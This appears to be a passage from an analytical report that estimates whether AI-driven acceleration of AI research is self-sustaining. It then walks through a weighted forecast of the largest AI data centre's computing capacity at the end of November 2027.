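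Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 gives 0.087, or a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and engineering is only part of research, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

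A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9%, the product of the three terms is about 0.56, so an improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.56 times as large, which leads to another 0.56 times as large as that, and so on. Together they add up to 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original improvement. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its AI twice as fast as a year earlier is therefore compatible with a loop below the threshold.

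The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. In Anthropic's surveys, the speed-up rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. At its usual pace, the index would have gained about nine points in that time, so the speed-up grew by about 13% per point. That is close to the threshold, although the surveys are only a rough guide. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

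Several things could stop the loop from strengthening. Researchers may run short of computing power for experiments, or find that new algorithms help only in larger training runs. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit, so their contribution would be large at first and shrink later. AI might also get better at optimising benchmarks but not at choosing research questions. Local opposition could be another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues report that it stopped at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026.

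A 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked which evidence would change people's minds. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Assuming AI had beaten human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Better-than-human results on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would have changed their forecasts little, since many already expected such results by 2027.

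Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that forecasters should revise assumptions behind late dates if AI automates more than half of AI research. The table lists observations that would help resolve each part of the dispute.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lead times will slow computing growth | Leading laboratories' computing spending grows less than 2.2-fold a year while their revenue keeps rising | Several more tenfold expansions take no longer than earlier ones |
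| Time horizons depend on computing growth | Horizon growth slows in proportion when computing growth does | Horizons keep doubling at the old pace after computing growth slows |
| AI's economic impact will grow more slowly than its recent trend | Each doubling of Nvidia's revenue takes longer than the last | Nvidia's revenue keeps doubling every year until 2030 |
| AI research is becoming self-sustaining | Controlled trials find productivity gains above 15% per index point, and the index accelerates without faster growth in staff or computing | Staff report larger speed-ups, but the index keeps rising by about 15 points a year |

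### A forecast for the largest AI data centre

A forecast of the largest AI data centre's computing capacity at the end of November 2027 shows how to apply these conditions. At the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest, with the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s.

The precedent is that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If growth continues at that rate from the current level, the starting point Farmer and Lafond recommend, capacity will reach 4.9 million H100s a year later.

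Epoch AI fitted the trend to only ten observations. When it varied their sizes and dates at random to reflect measurement error, the 5th and 95th percentiles for annual growth were 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. These correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.35 doublings, so P is 0.12.

The record also grows in jumps. It rose 4.7-fold in the year from 16 February 2025 but only about 2.4-fold in the year from 17 February, because the later starting point already included that day's doubling of Colossus 1. These jumps add an error of roughly 0.4 doublings to any one-year forecast, even if the trend holds.

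The lead-time estimate comes from sites already under way. Because lead times are two or three years, a site not yet started is unlikely to be the largest by November 2027. The table shows Epoch AI's projections from about June 2026 for the main candidates. Three earlier sites took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as projected to finish their remaining work, and the last column applies the lower figure.

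| Site | Projected capacity (H100 equivalents) | Projected date | Date with usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Goodnight | 2.0 million | October 2027 | April 2028 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | November 2027 | June 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | January 2028 | August 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate UAE | 2.0 million | January 2028 | August 2028 |

None of them would be complete by the end of November 2027, but companies open large sites in phases. Epoch AI expected Cedar Rapids to have its first million H100s in November 2026. If that phase is also late and the rest arrives at an even pace, the site will have about 2.5 million by the end of November 2027, more than Hyperion's two million. That is 0.74 doublings above Colossus 2. With no delay, Cedar Rapids would have 3.5 million, and with the longer delay 1.6 million. A standard deviation of 0.6 doublings is reasonable given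 this range and possible errors in the estimated size of each site, so M is 0.36.

T has to be large. No known site would reach 4.9 million H100s by then even on schedule, so the trend can continue only if Epoch AI has missed a site or a company expands one unusually fast. Epoch AI considers growth above the trend unlikely before 2029. An error of 0.9 doublings for changed causes, combined with 0.4 for uneven growth, makes T 0.97. The weight on the trend is then

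w = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12 + 0.97) = 0.25

The combined forecast is 0.25 × 1.71 + 0.75 × 0.74, or 0.98 doublings, which gives about 3.0 million H100s. Its standard deviation is 0.52 doublings, so the 80% range runs from 1.9 million to 4.7 million. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because Epoch AI estimates past and future sites in similar ways and could be wrong about both.

Epoch AI's general rule about lead times gives a rough check. At the current pace, tenfold growth takes 23 months. Adding a year makes it 35 months, or 2.2-fold growth a year, which gives 3.3 million H100s. This check starts from the same trend, so it isn't independent evidence.

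The trend deserves only a quarter of the weight here, mainly because forecasters can see most of the competing sites a year in advance. Progress at Cedar Rapids should change the forecast first. If the site catches up with its original schedule, the forecast rises to about 3.8 million, and if its delays match the worst earlier ones, it falls to 2.1 million. Satellite images of a larger site that Epoch AI had missed would justify a smaller transfer error, T. If T were 0.6 doublings, the weight on the trend would rise to 0.43 and the forecast would be 3.3 million. Developers could also install more efficient chips than Epoch AI assumes, which would raise capacity without new buildings.

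For November 2029, the trend should get more weight than it does here. Developers have not yet started many of the sites that could be the largest by then, so a list of current projects would miss them.
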